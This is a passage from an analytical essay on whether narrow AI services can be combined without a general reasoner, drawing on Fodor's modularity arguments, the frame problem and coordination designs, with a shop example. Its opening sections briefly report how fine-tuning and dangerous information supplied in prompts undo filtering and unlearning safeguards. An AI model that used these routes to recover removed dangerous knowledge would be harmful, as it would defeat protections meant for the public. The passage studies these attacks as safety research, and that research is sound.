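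*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests a newer method, which filters medical documents out of the training data and then uses some of them to make the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the model so that it predicts medical text less well. The paper compares this with filtering alone and with *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge after training has finished. It measures how much medical text a model needs in fine-tuning before it can predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

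In models with about a billion parameters, filtering alone withstood 100,000 tokens of further training, filtering followed by unlearning withstood 150,000, and the new method withstood 2.09 million, about twenty times as many as filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is still a small amount of text. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 20 billion in all, so an attacker could undo this part of the work with a ten-thousandth as much. The suppressed models were still worse at answering medical questions for some time after that. They also lost some ability in biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

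### Removing one subject or keeping only one

These experiments all take one subject out of a model and leave the others. To make a translator with narrow abilities, developers would have to do almost the opposite and remove everything that translation doesn't require. It is hard to say what translation doesn't require, because people can ask a translator to translate anything, including a manual on computer security.

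*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) identifies two further obstacles. One is that training only on the narrow task may not work. In experiments with an artificial task, networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of examples to learn a narrow skill within that range. This happened when skills built on one another, and broad training taught the simpler ones first. Nobody knows how many real jobs are like this, but if translation is one of them, a good translation system has to be broader at some point in its training than its job requires.

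The other obstacle comes up when developers try to cut a narrow model out of a general one. A network's skills often share components, so deleting one skill can damage another. The researchers tried to solve this by training the network to gather the wanted skills into particular components while it unlearned the rest. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related approach, in which developers confine dangerous knowledge to a few parameters during the original training and remove those parameters before release. The developer can then keep a complete version for trusted users. A supplier might one day use this to sell many narrow services from one general model, but it would still own that model.

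Even if dangerous knowledge is removed from a service, the service may regain access to it through the tools it is connected to. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would, because the models could still read and reason. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

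The same could happen in the shop without an attacker. A translator that had learned nothing about shipping could work out how a strike at Le Havre would affect delivery of the pans, if it could reason and had access to the purchasing records. An inspector therefore has to test each service with the connections it will have in use, and test it again whenever somebody adds one.

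## Whether specialised parts can reason in general: Fodor's argument that they cannot

Suppose an inspector has checked the shop's six services and found them all narrow. Something still has to identify a customer's aside about a strike as relevant to the price of cast-iron pans. If another narrow service could do this, a collection could have general capability without containing any general part. Fodor's work on the mind gives reasons to think that this is impossible.

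### Modules and encapsulation

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) set out to revive faculty psychology, the idea that the mind contains many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. He focused on modules and listed nine features typical of them. A module deals with a limited subject, starts automatically, works fast (within about half a second), produces fairly simple results and keeps its intermediate steps inaccessible to the rest of the mind. It also has its own brain circuits, develops on a regular timetable and breaks down in characteristic ways. Finally, a module is encapsulated, which means it can use only limited outside information while it processes an input. A system needs most of these features, not all, to count as a module, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor regarded encapsulation as more or less essential.

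The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard demonstration. Two lines of the same length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, because the visual system can't use that knowledge.

Encapsulation also explains several of the other features. A system with little information to consult can finish quickly and with little computation, and a system unaffected by what a person wants will run whether or not she wants it to. Critics doubt that perception is so isolated. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in a sentence about an orange, so their hearing seems to draw on the meaning of the sentence. Fodor's argument about reasoning can still hold even if hearing isn't a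 module, because the argument depends on what a module is.

In *Modularity*, the philosopher Richard Samuels (2026) distinguishes encapsulation from having a limited subject by when the limit applies. A limited subject restricts the inputs that a mechanism can process at all, while encapsulation restricts the information it can use once it has started. A translator that accepts text on any subject but can't open the shop's records has broad inputs and is strongly encapsulated. A pricing service that accepts only a product code, but can then consult every record in the shop, has narrow inputs and is weakly encapsulated. Of the terms used for checking services, "narrow connections" is closest to encapsulation.

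### Why forming beliefs takes more than a module

Fodor gave the name *central systems* to the parts of the mind that form beliefs and make decisions. His argument that they aren't modules goes as follows:

1. Central systems fix beliefs, which means that they settle what to accept on the available evidence.
2. Fixing beliefs is *isotropic*, since any piece of knowledge may turn out to bear on any question. It is also *Quinean* (after the philosopher W. V. Quine), since the support for a belief depends partly on properties of the whole body of belief, such as its simplicity.
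3. An encapsulated system can't do isotropic and Quinean reasoning, because it can't reach most of the knowledge that might matter.
4. So an encapsulated system can't fix beliefs.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So central systems are not modules.

The shop's email shows what isotropy means in practice. Before it arrived, nobody would have listed French dockers among the things that affect the price of a pan. The owner couldn't give a pricing module its own store of everything relevant to prices, because she would have to know in advance which facts would become relevant. Scientists can't know this in advance either. In the nineteenth century, physicists' estimates of the Sun's age seemed to leave too little time for natural selection, so a calculation about the Sun's heat counted as evidence against a theory about plants and animals.

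The Quinean part applies when the owner decides whether to believe the customer. Suppose the port has promised on its website that work will be normal next week. If she accepts that there will be a strike, she has to reject that promise and anything she believed because of it, such as her supplier's delivery date. A cautious reasoner prefers the belief that disturbs the fewest others. She can't find out which belief that is by studying the email more closely, because the answer depends on everything else she believes.

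The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three ways to block the argument. The first is to deny that forming beliefs draws on all of a person's knowledge, but the argument requires only that it draw on a good deal of it, which it plainly does. The second is to claim that an encapsulated system can do such reasoning anyway, which comes close to a contradiction. The third is to deny that modules must be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, a leading defender of massive modularity, did this in a 2006 book, requiring only that a module be unable to reach *some* of the information outside it.

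A mind could well consist of modules in this weaker sense. But the weaker definition doesn't help anyone who wants narrow AI services, because a service that could read every record in the shop except the payroll would still count as a module.

### Two more arguments, from 2000

Fodor returned to the subject in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), an attack on evolutionary psychologists who thought that the whole mind is made of modules. One of its arguments concerns *inference to the best explanation*, in which a person accepts whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. A good explanation is usually a simple one. Fodor argued that simplicity is a global property, meaning that it depends on how a belief fits with others, whereas computation, as he understood it, is local. Each step of a computation depends only on the parts of the symbols it operates on and how those parts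 are arranged. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, quotes Fodor's comparison with the spelling of a word, which a person can see without looking outside the word.

Suppose two shop owners read the sentence "the dockers will strike on Monday". The first has been wondering why freight prices have jumped and why a supplier wants to ship early, and a strike would explain both. The second has just read that the dockers' union signed a pay deal, so a strike would puzzle her. The sentence makes the first owner's picture of the world simpler and the second owner's more complicated, so a process that examines only the sentence can't determine how much it simplifies. A computer could avoid this problem by treating everything an owner believes as one enormous sentence. Simplicity would then be a property of the sentence itself, but the computer would have to work through all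 of it for every small decision.

Wilson objects that Fodor never made clear what counts as a global property, and that rules of good reasoning don't show how people reason. Perhaps we ought to prefer the simplest overall theory, but creatures with limited time may do something much rougher. This is a fair criticism of Fodor as a psychologist, but it has less force for AI, because someone who buys a general system wants it to reason well, however people reason. Steven Pinker, whose book Fodor was attacking, replies in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that Fodor argued against a claim Pinker hadn't made. Pinker had claimed that the mind is a computational system, while Fodor had argued against its having the architecture of a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory. If other kinds of computation can consider many things together, showing that a Turing machine reasons badly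 about simplicity doesn't settle what computers can do.

The other argument is the *input problem*. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed a module for thinking about social exchanges, such as favours and debts. Before that module can start, something has to recognise that two people are making an exchange rather than, for example, having a fight. That recogniser must deal with fights as well as exchanges, so it is less specialised than the module it serves. One could replace it with two specialised recognisers, one for each, but then something would have to decide which scenes go to which recogniser. Fodor concluded that at some point there has to be a mechanism that isn't specialised.

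In the shop, this mechanism is the component that sorts incoming messages. It has to accept complaints, orders, invoices and news about ports, but accepting every kind of input doesn't require much reasoning. A postal worker can sort letters on any subject by reading only the postcode. Carruthers argues similarly in *On Fodor's Problem* that a system in the mind might take any thought as input and still draw on very little information to process it.

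The input problem therefore shows only that a collection needs a part with broad inputs. The sorter would also need broad knowledge if the right destination depended on facts that aren't in the message, as it did with the dockers. The trouble for a wholly modular system comes from combining the input problem with isotropy. Massive-modularity theorists have offered architectures without a central sorter, and Dan Sperber's *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) even treats Fodor's new arguments as favouring massive modularity on balance.

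### The frame problem

*Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor, separates his worry about global properties from a worry about relevance. The relevance worry is better known as the *frame problem*, a name first used in 1969 for a much narrower problem in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the narrower problem with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they leave open the possibility that moving it changed its colour. The designer has to add a rule for nearly every pair of an action and a property it doesn't change. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that comes to almost 100,000 extra rules. Researchers in logic have since more or less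 solved this narrower problem.

Philosophers took over the name for a wider problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without checking everything. Patrick Hayes, who had described the original problem with John McCarthy, complained that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", as quoted by Stephens (2008) in *How to Stop Thinking*. Stephens also retells Daniel Dennett's story about three robots, each of which has to fetch its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The first pulls out the wagon with the battery on it and is blown up, because it didn't consider that the bomb was on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off.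 The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

Checking everything is impractical because the number of possible combinations of beliefs grows so quickly. Suppose the shop's owner has just 50 beliefs that might affect her prices. She could go through them one at a time quickly, but she could miss what matters, because the strike is important only in combination with the shipping route, the arrival date and the stock in the warehouse. Any subset of her beliefs might matter in this way, and 50 beliefs have 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A computer that examined a million subsets a second would need about 36 years to check them all. With ten more beliefs, it would need more than 36,000 years.

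She could consider only combinations of four beliefs. With 50 beliefs, there are only 230,300 of these. But a real business has far more than 50 facts to consider, and 10,000 facts yield about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations of four. She might also need to combine more than four.

Computers can now search very quickly, but according to the encyclopedia's entry, speed isn't the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, without reading the whole internet each time, but somebody has to think of the two words first. The mystery is how anyone works out that they matter to the task in hand. The shop's owner could quickly find every product that passes through Le Havre, but only after it had occurred to her to look. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem", the problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

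### Does ordinary thinking meet Fodor's standard?

People do form beliefs and act on them without taking 36 years, so Fodor may have set the standard too high. Carruthers thinks he did, by modelling individual thought on science. Science is public and social, relies on books and written records, and changes over months or centuries. A person thinking alone has seconds or minutes and often no written help, so there is no reason to expect her to achieve what science does.

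Carruthers proposes a way of testing a new claim that takes less computation than comparing it with every belief one has. Someone who hears that buffaloes are dangerous searches her memory for what she knows about buffaloes and about harmless things, and looks for a conflict. Meanwhile, specialised modules can infer consequences, which give her more to search for. To explain how a listener works out what a speaker means, Carruthers borrows a rule from Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson, in which the listener starts with the most obvious interpretation and stops at the first that yields enough useful information.

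This is plausible as a description of everyday thinking. Fodor replied that a shortcut has to limit what it considers, and that the original question was how to set that limit. The buffalo search works because the claim contains the word "buffaloes", but the customer's remark didn't mention pans. An owner following Carruthers's method would search her beliefs about dockers and strikes, and would reach the pans only if she happened to have stored the shipping route under the name of the port.

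The objection is also harder to apply to AI. Carruthers can say that individual minds don't have to do what science does, but Drexler expects AI services to automate research collectively. A shop also differs from a person thinking alone, because it keeps written records, involves several people and can take a week to make a decision. Even if Fodor's comparison with science is unfair to individual minds, it may describe quite well what a comprehensive set of services would have to achieve.

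Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, go further than Carruthers and argue that nothing could meet Fodor's standard. He required that a reasoner never choose arbitrarily which of the possibly relevant evidence to consider. But people usually learn what was relevant only afterwards. If they knew beforehand, Dietrich and Fields point out, they would already know which facts lead to a cure for AIDS or to warm superconductors. No computer can meet Fodor's standard, and the paper argues that no other physical system can either, which would include the brain.

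If that is right, the second premise is false in its strong form. Human reasoning isn't perfectly isotropic, and the shop's owner might easily have read the email and missed the remark. The argument still works with a weaker premise, that a person can sometimes use any piece of her knowledge on any question, though she may not find the right one. A module with no access to the purchasing records can never use them, so it fails even this weaker standard. The weaker standard is also more sensible for judging a collection of services, because the software that coordinates them only has to notice about as much as the owner does to replace her.

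The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a related point from Samuels (2005) to answer a well-known argument for massive modularity. According to that argument, the mind must consist of modules because a system that could consult all of a person's beliefs would never finish. Samuels replied that a system can have access to everything without searching everything. For example, someone with a library card can borrow any book in the library without having to read them all before writing an essay.

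This removes a reason for believing in massive modularity. It also weakens Fodor's pessimism, since he thought nobody had any idea how a computer could reason without encapsulation. If Samuels is right, engineers may be able to build a general reasoner, but that doesn't show that a collection of modules could replace it.

Dividing the work among modules does not remove the difficulty either. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examine the claim that a massively modular mind would avoid impossible amounts of computation. They argue that this only moves the computation to evolution, which would have had to find a suitable set of modules. In AI, developers and their training methods would have to find the modules. They could do this for a fixed list of tasks, but it is much harder for the indefinite range of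 tasks that general capability involves.

### Language models as a possible counterexample

When Carruthers wrote *On Fodor's Problem* in the early 2000s, he could dismiss artificial neural networks as mostly limited to recognising patterns. But language models are neural networks, and they reason about almost any subject. They seem to do what Fodor thought no well-understood computer could, so it matters how they do it.

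Nearly all of them are *transformers*, a design built around a mechanism called attention. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a transformer first turns each token of its text into a list of numbers. At every layer, it then updates each token's numbers by mixing in information from the other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class".

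The text a model is processing is its *context*. The model can relate any item in the context to any other, and nobody has to specify in advance which pairs will matter. For 50 items, a layer needs at most 2,500 comparisons (50 × 50), whereas the items have 1.1 × 10¹⁵ subsets. The next layer works on the results, so the model can build up connections among three or four items without listing every possible group. It may miss some connections, as people do.

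If the shop's owner put the customer's email, the shipping routes and the stock figures into one context, a good model would probably infer that the strike threatened the supply of pans. It could also compare the strike with everything else in the context, including the notice from the port. This is a modest version of the Quinean reasoning that Fodor thought computers couldn't do. In effect, the context is the enormous sentence that seemed to need too much computation to process.

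Language models are good evidence against Fodor's pessimism about computers, but they don't refute his argument about modules. A language model without tools looks encapsulated, since it can use only its input and what it learned in training. If it were encapsulated, its isotropic reasoning would contradict Fodor's third premise. But that would require its context to count as input in his sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that information a system draws on while it works must not count as input, because otherwise every system would be encapsulated. Someone who pastes all the shop's records into the context gives the model access to the shop's knowledge, so the model is unencapsulated with respect to those records. A language model that can do many kinds of task was never a module anyway.

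They also leave part of the frame problem unsolved, because something has to choose what enters the context. Suppose the shop's records come to 50 million tokens and the model can take in at most a million at a time, a fiftieth of the total. When a customer emails to complain about a late parcel, a simple search program might pick the documents that most resemble the email. It would find the returns policy and some earlier complaints, but it could easily leave out the route that the pans take. The model couldn't then use that record, however well it reasoned about the rest.

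The owner could choose the documents herself, or she could let the model run its own searches. A capable model might read the email and search for what the shop buys through Le Havre, and this would often work. But then the general model decides what is relevant, and it now also has access to all of the shop's records.

Most recent tests of language models on the frame problem begin after somebody has made this choice. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, put 13 models in the role of a city guide and gave them ten facts, including an apartment building that might collapse, mimosas in bloom and train delays. Each model had to identify which facts affected the route to a library. The test then added that a path was closed and that the visitor wanted to go on to a museum by train, so the train delays became relevant.

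OpenAI's o3 scored an average of 53.6 out of 60 over five attempts, and the other three commercial models scored between 41 and 47. Several of the smallest models scored close to zero. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, graded the answers, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but the gap between the large and small models is too big for the grading to explain. The question supplied all ten facts, however, and ten facts have only 1,024 subsets. The test shows that large models can sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones in a short list and revise their selection when the task changes. It doesn't show whether they can find the ten facts among millions, which is a different skill.

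Keeping track of what an action changes can be difficult even when all the information is present. *ProRAC (2025)* introduces a method in which a language model answers questions about actions by working through their results. The paper links the remaining errors to the frame problem and two related problems. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, such as a spoon moving when a robot lifts the cup that holds it. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true before an action can succeed. Results depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V3 did best overall, while the method sometimes did worse than ordinary prompting with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The errors therefore depend at least partly on the model's capability, and newer models have probably reduced them. In a shop, a ramification error might mean that the software records the late container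 but not the resulting delay to the pan lids inside it.

Millière and Buckner caution that a model can pass such tests for the wrong reasons, perhaps because its training data contained similar questions, and can fail them for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. One question about a library is a small sample, whether the model passes or fails. A more useful test for a collection of services would hide an important fact in an unlikely record, give the software no hint that the fact mattered, and compare how often the software and an experienced employee found it.

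### What a general collection has to contain

If Fodor is right, a collection with general capability must contain a part that isn't narrow. General capability includes handling problems that nobody foresaw, and the information needed to solve such a problem may be anywhere in the system. A service that can reach only its own input and its own store can't use information held elsewhere. Some other part must therefore have wide access to the system's information and be able to recognise what is useful.

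This part needs broad connections and abilities, but its job can sound modest. The shop might buy a product called a mail sorter, whose only job is to send each message to the right service. If the sorter can send the email about the dockers to the pricing service with a note about the pans, it is doing the reasoning that Fodor assigned to central systems. An inspector should ask what a sorter can read and what it would do with an unusual message.

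This part can be a person rather than software. At present it is the owner, and all six services can stay narrow as long as she reads the post and decides what it affects. Drexler's proposal allows for this, since people can choose the goals and make the important decisions. But each time she hands over some of this work, the collection either gains a more general component or becomes less able to cope with surprises.

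Many collections don't need to be general, and Fodor's argument doesn't apply to those. A payroll office could connect a dozen narrow services with fixed rules and run for years, because the law and the office's contracts settle in advance most of what can affect a payslip. The shop could do the same if its owner accepted that no rule would cover the television chef. She would occasionally run out of pans, but she might reasonably accept that in exchange for software she can understand and check.

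## How specialised parts might coordinate without a general reasoner

Fodor concluded that modules alone could not connect a remark about dockers to the price of a pan, because no module has access to all the knowledge that might be relevant. Massive-modularity theorists have responded with designs in which narrow parts share something simple, such as a pool of information or a common language, so that a fact one part produces can change what another does. These designs are meant to explain the human mind, but an engineer could build versions of them from AI services.

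These theorists use the word "module" more loosely than Fodor did. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define a module by the job it evolved to do and don't require it to be encapsulated. They distinguish how much information a mechanism can access from how much it can process. A search engine, an example they take from Pinker, can access the whole web but does only one kind of thing with it. The shop could have a similar service, permitted to open every record but able only to find dates.

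### A common pool of information

Fodor's input problem arises only if something has to deliver each input to the right module. The anthropologist Clark Barrett replied that living cells work without such delivery. An enzyme is a molecule, usually a protein, that speeds up a particular chemical reaction. It moves in the same fluid as thousands of other molecules and acts only on those that fit its binding site, so nothing has to direct sugar to the enzyme that breaks it down. Similarly, light and sound reach both eyes and ears, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound.

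Barrett (2005) turned this into a model of the mind in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*:

1. Information goes into a common pool, and nothing sorts it by type.
2. Each module has a template, which specifies the form of the inputs it can use. The module takes any item that fits.
3. The module performs its operation and returns the result to the pool, where other modules may find it.
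4. The module can also attach a tag, which changes how other modules treat the item or regulates what they do.

Tags let the system respond to circumstances. In the shop, the translation service could tag a customer's remark as unconfirmed, and the pricing service could be set to ignore unconfirmed items until a second report arrived.

A template can also accept inputs its designer never intended. Barrett and Kurzban stress that a module responds to the form of its input, so a face detector will react to anything with the right arrangement of shapes. In the shop, a template for order numbers would accept a supplier's invoice number if the two had the same format.

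### The strike email in the pool

The shop's six services could share such a pool. When the email from Lyon arrives, this is what happens:

1. The translation service takes any text that isn't in English, so it takes the email and posts a translation.
2. The delivery service takes order numbers. It finds one in the translation and posts the parcel's location.
3. The reply service takes a complaint together with a parcel's location, and drafts an apology.
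4. The sentence about the dockers is still in the pool. Forecasting needs a product and a period, pricing needs a product, a stock level and an arrival date, and purchasing needs a product and a shortfall. The sentence contains none of these, so no service takes it.

Every service has worked correctly, yet the price of the pans hasn't changed.

The owner could fix this by adding two small services, without any one service having to handle the whole problem from strike to price. The first would detect reports that work has stopped at a named place and post "delay at Le Havre from Monday, probably three weeks", using a standard guess for the length. The second would take any delay with a place name, look up which goods pass through that place and post a new arrival date for the pans. The forecasting service would then find the shortage, and the pricing service would raise the price to make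 the stock last.

The best argument for modular designs is that a seemingly single act of insight may be a chain of small steps, each simple enough for a narrow service to perform.

The chain works only if somebody has supplied every link. The television chef who praises cast iron would still be a problem, because the chef's praise isn't a delay. The owner could try a much broader template that posts a connection whenever a word in a message also appears in the shop's records. It would catch "Le Havre" and "cast iron" just by looking up words, but it would also catch "Monday" and "parcel". If an email contains 12 such words and each appears in 50 records, the pool gains 600 connections, of which perhaps one matters.

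A collection might also acquire new templates by learning. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and relevance*, suggests that most innate modules are specialised learning mechanisms that produce further modules. A rat that falls ill after eating something new will avoid that food from then on, and each aversion may be a tiny module. Similarly, after the shop had run out of pans once, Drexler's development services could build a service that monitors for strikes. The collection would then be ready for the next strike, but it would still miss each new kind of surprise at least once. General capability includes learning to do new tasks, so a collection like this might eventually qualify, though it would learn many of its lessons too late to prevent the first failure.

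Hung (2014) is less optimistic, arguing in *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* that the model escapes the endless series of sorters only by accepting serious drawbacks. In software, one likely drawback is that every service has to check every item. Six services and 500 items a day need only 3,000 checks, but a platform with 1,000 services and 10 million items needs 10 billion. Programmers can reduce this number with an index, so it probably doesn't make the model unworkable.

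Hung's other objection is harder to answer. He accepts that modules could communicate through the pool, but argues that general thought must also respond to what information means, and the enzyme model responds only to its form. A template that looks for the word "strike" would accept "these pans strike me as heavy" and miss "the port will be shut from Monday". Barrett and Kurzban had already argued that brain systems can respond only to form, since neurons have no access to the meaning of what they process. If so, people's grasp of meaning must somehow come from mechanisms that respond to form. That is a reasonable reply about brains, but an engineer couldn't use it to work out how to write the template.

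### Drexler's matching of tasks to services

In section 39 of his report, Drexler proposes a method for assigning tasks to services. It represents both as *vectors*, lists of numbers that give each one a position in a space. Similar tasks lie close together, and a new task goes to the service nearest to it.

A small example needs only two numbers, one for how much a task concerns prices and one for how much it concerns buying stock. The pricing service is at (1, 0) and the purchasing service at (0, 1). The owner asks whether to reorder pans before the foundry raises its prices, and this task is at (0.6, 0.8). To compare the task with a service, the software multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results:

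- Pricing: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6
- Purchasing: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

All three vectors have a length of 1, so a higher score means the task and the service are closer. Purchasing scores higher, at 0.8 against 0.6. Real systems use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, learned from large amounts of text, but the arithmetic is the same.

In Barrett's model, each module decides for itself whether an item fits a template. Drexler's method gives every service a score, so something has to compare the scores, but finding the largest of a few numbers takes no intelligence. The method also handles differences in wording better, since "the dockers will strike" and "the port will be shut" should have similar vectors. However, some service always scores highest, even when none is suitable, so the software needs a minimum score and must report that no service can do the job if none reaches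 it.

The email from Lyon shows what else can go wrong. Suppose a third number measures how much a message needs a reply, so that the reply service is at (0, 0, 1) and purchasing is at (0, 1, 0). Most of the email is a complaint, which might put it at (0, 0.28, 0.96). Its match with the reply service is then 0.96 and its match with purchasing is 0.28, so the software sends it only to the reply service. The software could instead match each sentence separately, and the sentence about the dockers might then be much closer to purchasing.

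That would depend on the program that turns sentences into vectors. To place the sentence about the port strike well, the program must have learned that such strikes delay goods, and to handle the television chef, it must have learned something about fashion in cookware. If it handles most surprises well, it contains a great deal of general knowledge, even though it only outputs lists of numbers. An inspector could easily overlook the program, because a supplier would probably describe it as part of the search function.

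Some evidence suggests that choosing between specialised parts can take little computation. In a *mixture-of-experts* network, a small component called a selector activates only a few of many sub-networks for each input. Drexler notes that this can increase a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation, and gives translation as one application. But developers usually train the selector and the sub-networks together, so that each adapts to the other. Six services from six suppliers would not have been trained this way, and a selector might have little information about what they can do.

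### Competition for processing time

A system with many possible connections has to select which ones to pursue. Sperber accepts that there would be a "computational explosion" if every module had to process every input that fitted it. He avoids this by rejecting Fodor's view that modules run automatically. Sperber would recognise his Paris dentist at once if they met face to face. But if the dentist were among thirty people at a lecture in London, Sperber might look straight at him and recognise him only near the end, even though his face-recognition module had a suitable input all along. Similarly, in an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people watching a basketball exercise failed to see a person in a gorilla costume walk through the players and thump its chest.

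Sperber's explanation is that modules compete for the brain's limited energy:

1. A suitable input gives a module some activation, but not necessarily enough for the module to finish its work.
2. Some modules start with an advantage. These include modules that detect danger, those that serve a person's lasting interests, and those connected to whatever the person is already thinking about.
3. As a module works, physical signs in the brain reflect how much effort it is using and how much its results are changing elsewhere.
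4. Energy flows towards the modules that produce large effects for little effort. They finish, and their results become inputs for others.

The competition is supposed to favour relevant information, in a sense of "relevant" that Sperber developed with Deirdre Wilson. Information is relevant in a context if the two together lead to conclusions that neither leads to alone. Neither the news of the strike nor the fact that the pans come through Le Havre implies that the pans will be late, but together they do.

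Relevance rises with the benefit of the conclusions and falls with the effort needed to reach them. In Sperber's example, a doctor tells a patient "you have flu". She could convey the same thing by saying that the patient has a disease spelled with the sixth, twelfth and twenty-first letters of the alphabet, but this would be less relevant because the patient would have to work it out.

On this account, no part of the brain needs to calculate relevance. Sperber compares the process to the way muscles receive roughly the right amount of blood without any part of the body calculating how much they need. He doubts that a central component does most of the allocation, for the same reason he expects markets to outperform central planning.

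Software could imitate this by giving each line of work short periods of computing time and counting the new conclusions it produces. Suppose that over three periods, work on the late parcel produces 5, 3 and 1 conclusions, while work on the strike produces 1, 2 and 3. The parcel has the higher total, 9 to 6, but the strike gets the next period because its output is rising while the parcel's is falling. Sperber uses this kind of reasoning about trends to explain how present activity could indicate what is worth pursuing.

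But counting conclusions rewards quantity. Dennett's second robot would have scored very well, even though it was still proving things about its wheels when the bomb went off. Sperber answers that a brain can treat every change in its knowledge as a benefit, because natural selection has probably removed procedures that did more harm than good. The shop's software didn't evolve, so its developers would have to train it on records of which conclusions the owner used, and those records would contain few examples of rare events. Evolved responses can also become outdated, as when people in cities jump at loud noises that pose no danger.

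Sperber calls his account vague and speculative, and says it needs formal models and more evidence. The account also predicts failures like the one with the gorilla. In December, when hundreds of complaints about parcels arrive every day, handling them could easily use all the computing time that would have gone to the strike.

### Sentences that join the parts together

Carruthers gives language the job of combining information from different modules. His design runs in a cycle:

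1. Specialised modules produce thoughts about their own subjects, such as the shape of a room or the colour of a wall.
2. The language system turns these thoughts into sentences.
3. It joins sentences that refer to the same thing. If one sentence places a toy in a corner beside a long wall, and another places it near a blue wall, the joined sentence can describe a single wall that is both long and blue.
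4. The person hears the joined sentence in her head, as inner speech.
5. The part of the language system that understands speech passes the sentence to all the modules, which draw their own conclusions from it, and the cycle starts again.

In the shop, one service might post "the pans come through Le Havre" and another "the dockers at Le Havre will strike from Monday". A joining component would detect the shared name and produce "the pans come through Le Havre, where the dockers will strike from Monday". Every service would receive this sentence, including purchasing, which handles sentences about pans. The joining component could do this without information about why the connection mattered.

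Carruthers adds a *supposer*, which makes up new sentences from similarities and past associations. For example, a child notices that a banana is shaped like a telephone, supposes that it is one and pretends to call her grandmother on it. The shop's version might produce "suppose the container is three weeks late". The forecasting and pricing services could then work out the consequences, as long as the software treated this as a supposition and didn't order more pans because of it.

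Carruthers admits that something must select which thoughts to put into words, and that he has not explained what. If six services each post 20 sentences, there are 7,140 possible pairs. He hopes that some sentences will stand out automatically, as a loud noise does, because otherwise the mind would need an executive, and all the real intelligence would be hidden there. He also needs a way to direct modules towards the problem at hand, and suggests that something like attention might do it. Sperber's competition could fill both gaps, but it is mostly a sketch.

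For AI services, the joining step raises a different difficulty. A simple program can join two sentences that both contain "Le Havre", but it would fail if the customer had written "the big port in Normandy", because joining the sentences would then require knowledge of which port that was. Carruthers could treat the human language system as a module with its own store of grammar, but the AI systems that now combine sentences best are general language models. An engineer who built his design today would probably put a general component in the middle of it, though this doesn't refute his theory of the mind.

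### Broadcasting one item at a time

Another design is the global workspace, which Bernard Baars developed as a theory of consciousness. Shanahan and Baars (2005) use it to answer Fodor in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*. They think he imagined a central process that has to search everything a person knows for what is relevant. They ask instead how the relevant information could reach that process without a search.

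In one proposed design, many specialised processes run at the same time, and each monitors the situation for anything relevant to its task. When one finds something, it competes for access to a shared workspace. The workspace holds very little, but whatever enters it goes out to every process. The processes respond, another competition follows, and a coherent sequence of thoughts results. For example, when a person sees an elephant in an inkblot, a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes has responded to the blot and won the competition. The person doesn't have to consider whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on.

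The paper mentions one simple way to run the competition, in which each process gives its own information a score for relevance and the highest score wins. The shop's services could do this as follows:

| Round | Highest score | What goes to every service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reply service, 0.8 | A customer's parcel is late |
| 2 | Strike detector, 0.6 | The dockers at Le Havre will strike from Monday |
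| 3 | Shipping records service, 0.9 | The pans will probably arrive three weeks late |
| 4 | Forecasting service, 0.7 | The shop will be 120 pans short |

The strike detector also scored its news 0.6 in the first round, but it had to wait until the reply service had dealt with the parcel. The shipping records service had nothing to submit until it received the news of the strike. Since only one item goes out at a time, the services never have to handle 600 connections at once.

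Coordination here depends mostly on the scores. If the strike detector had scored its news at 0.2, higher-scoring items might have kept it out of the workspace all day. A service that scored everything at 0.99 would shut out the rest. The selector only has to find the highest number, but the numbers must be comparable across services that different people designed for different jobs. Somebody also has to include a strike detector to begin with, as with Barrett's templates.

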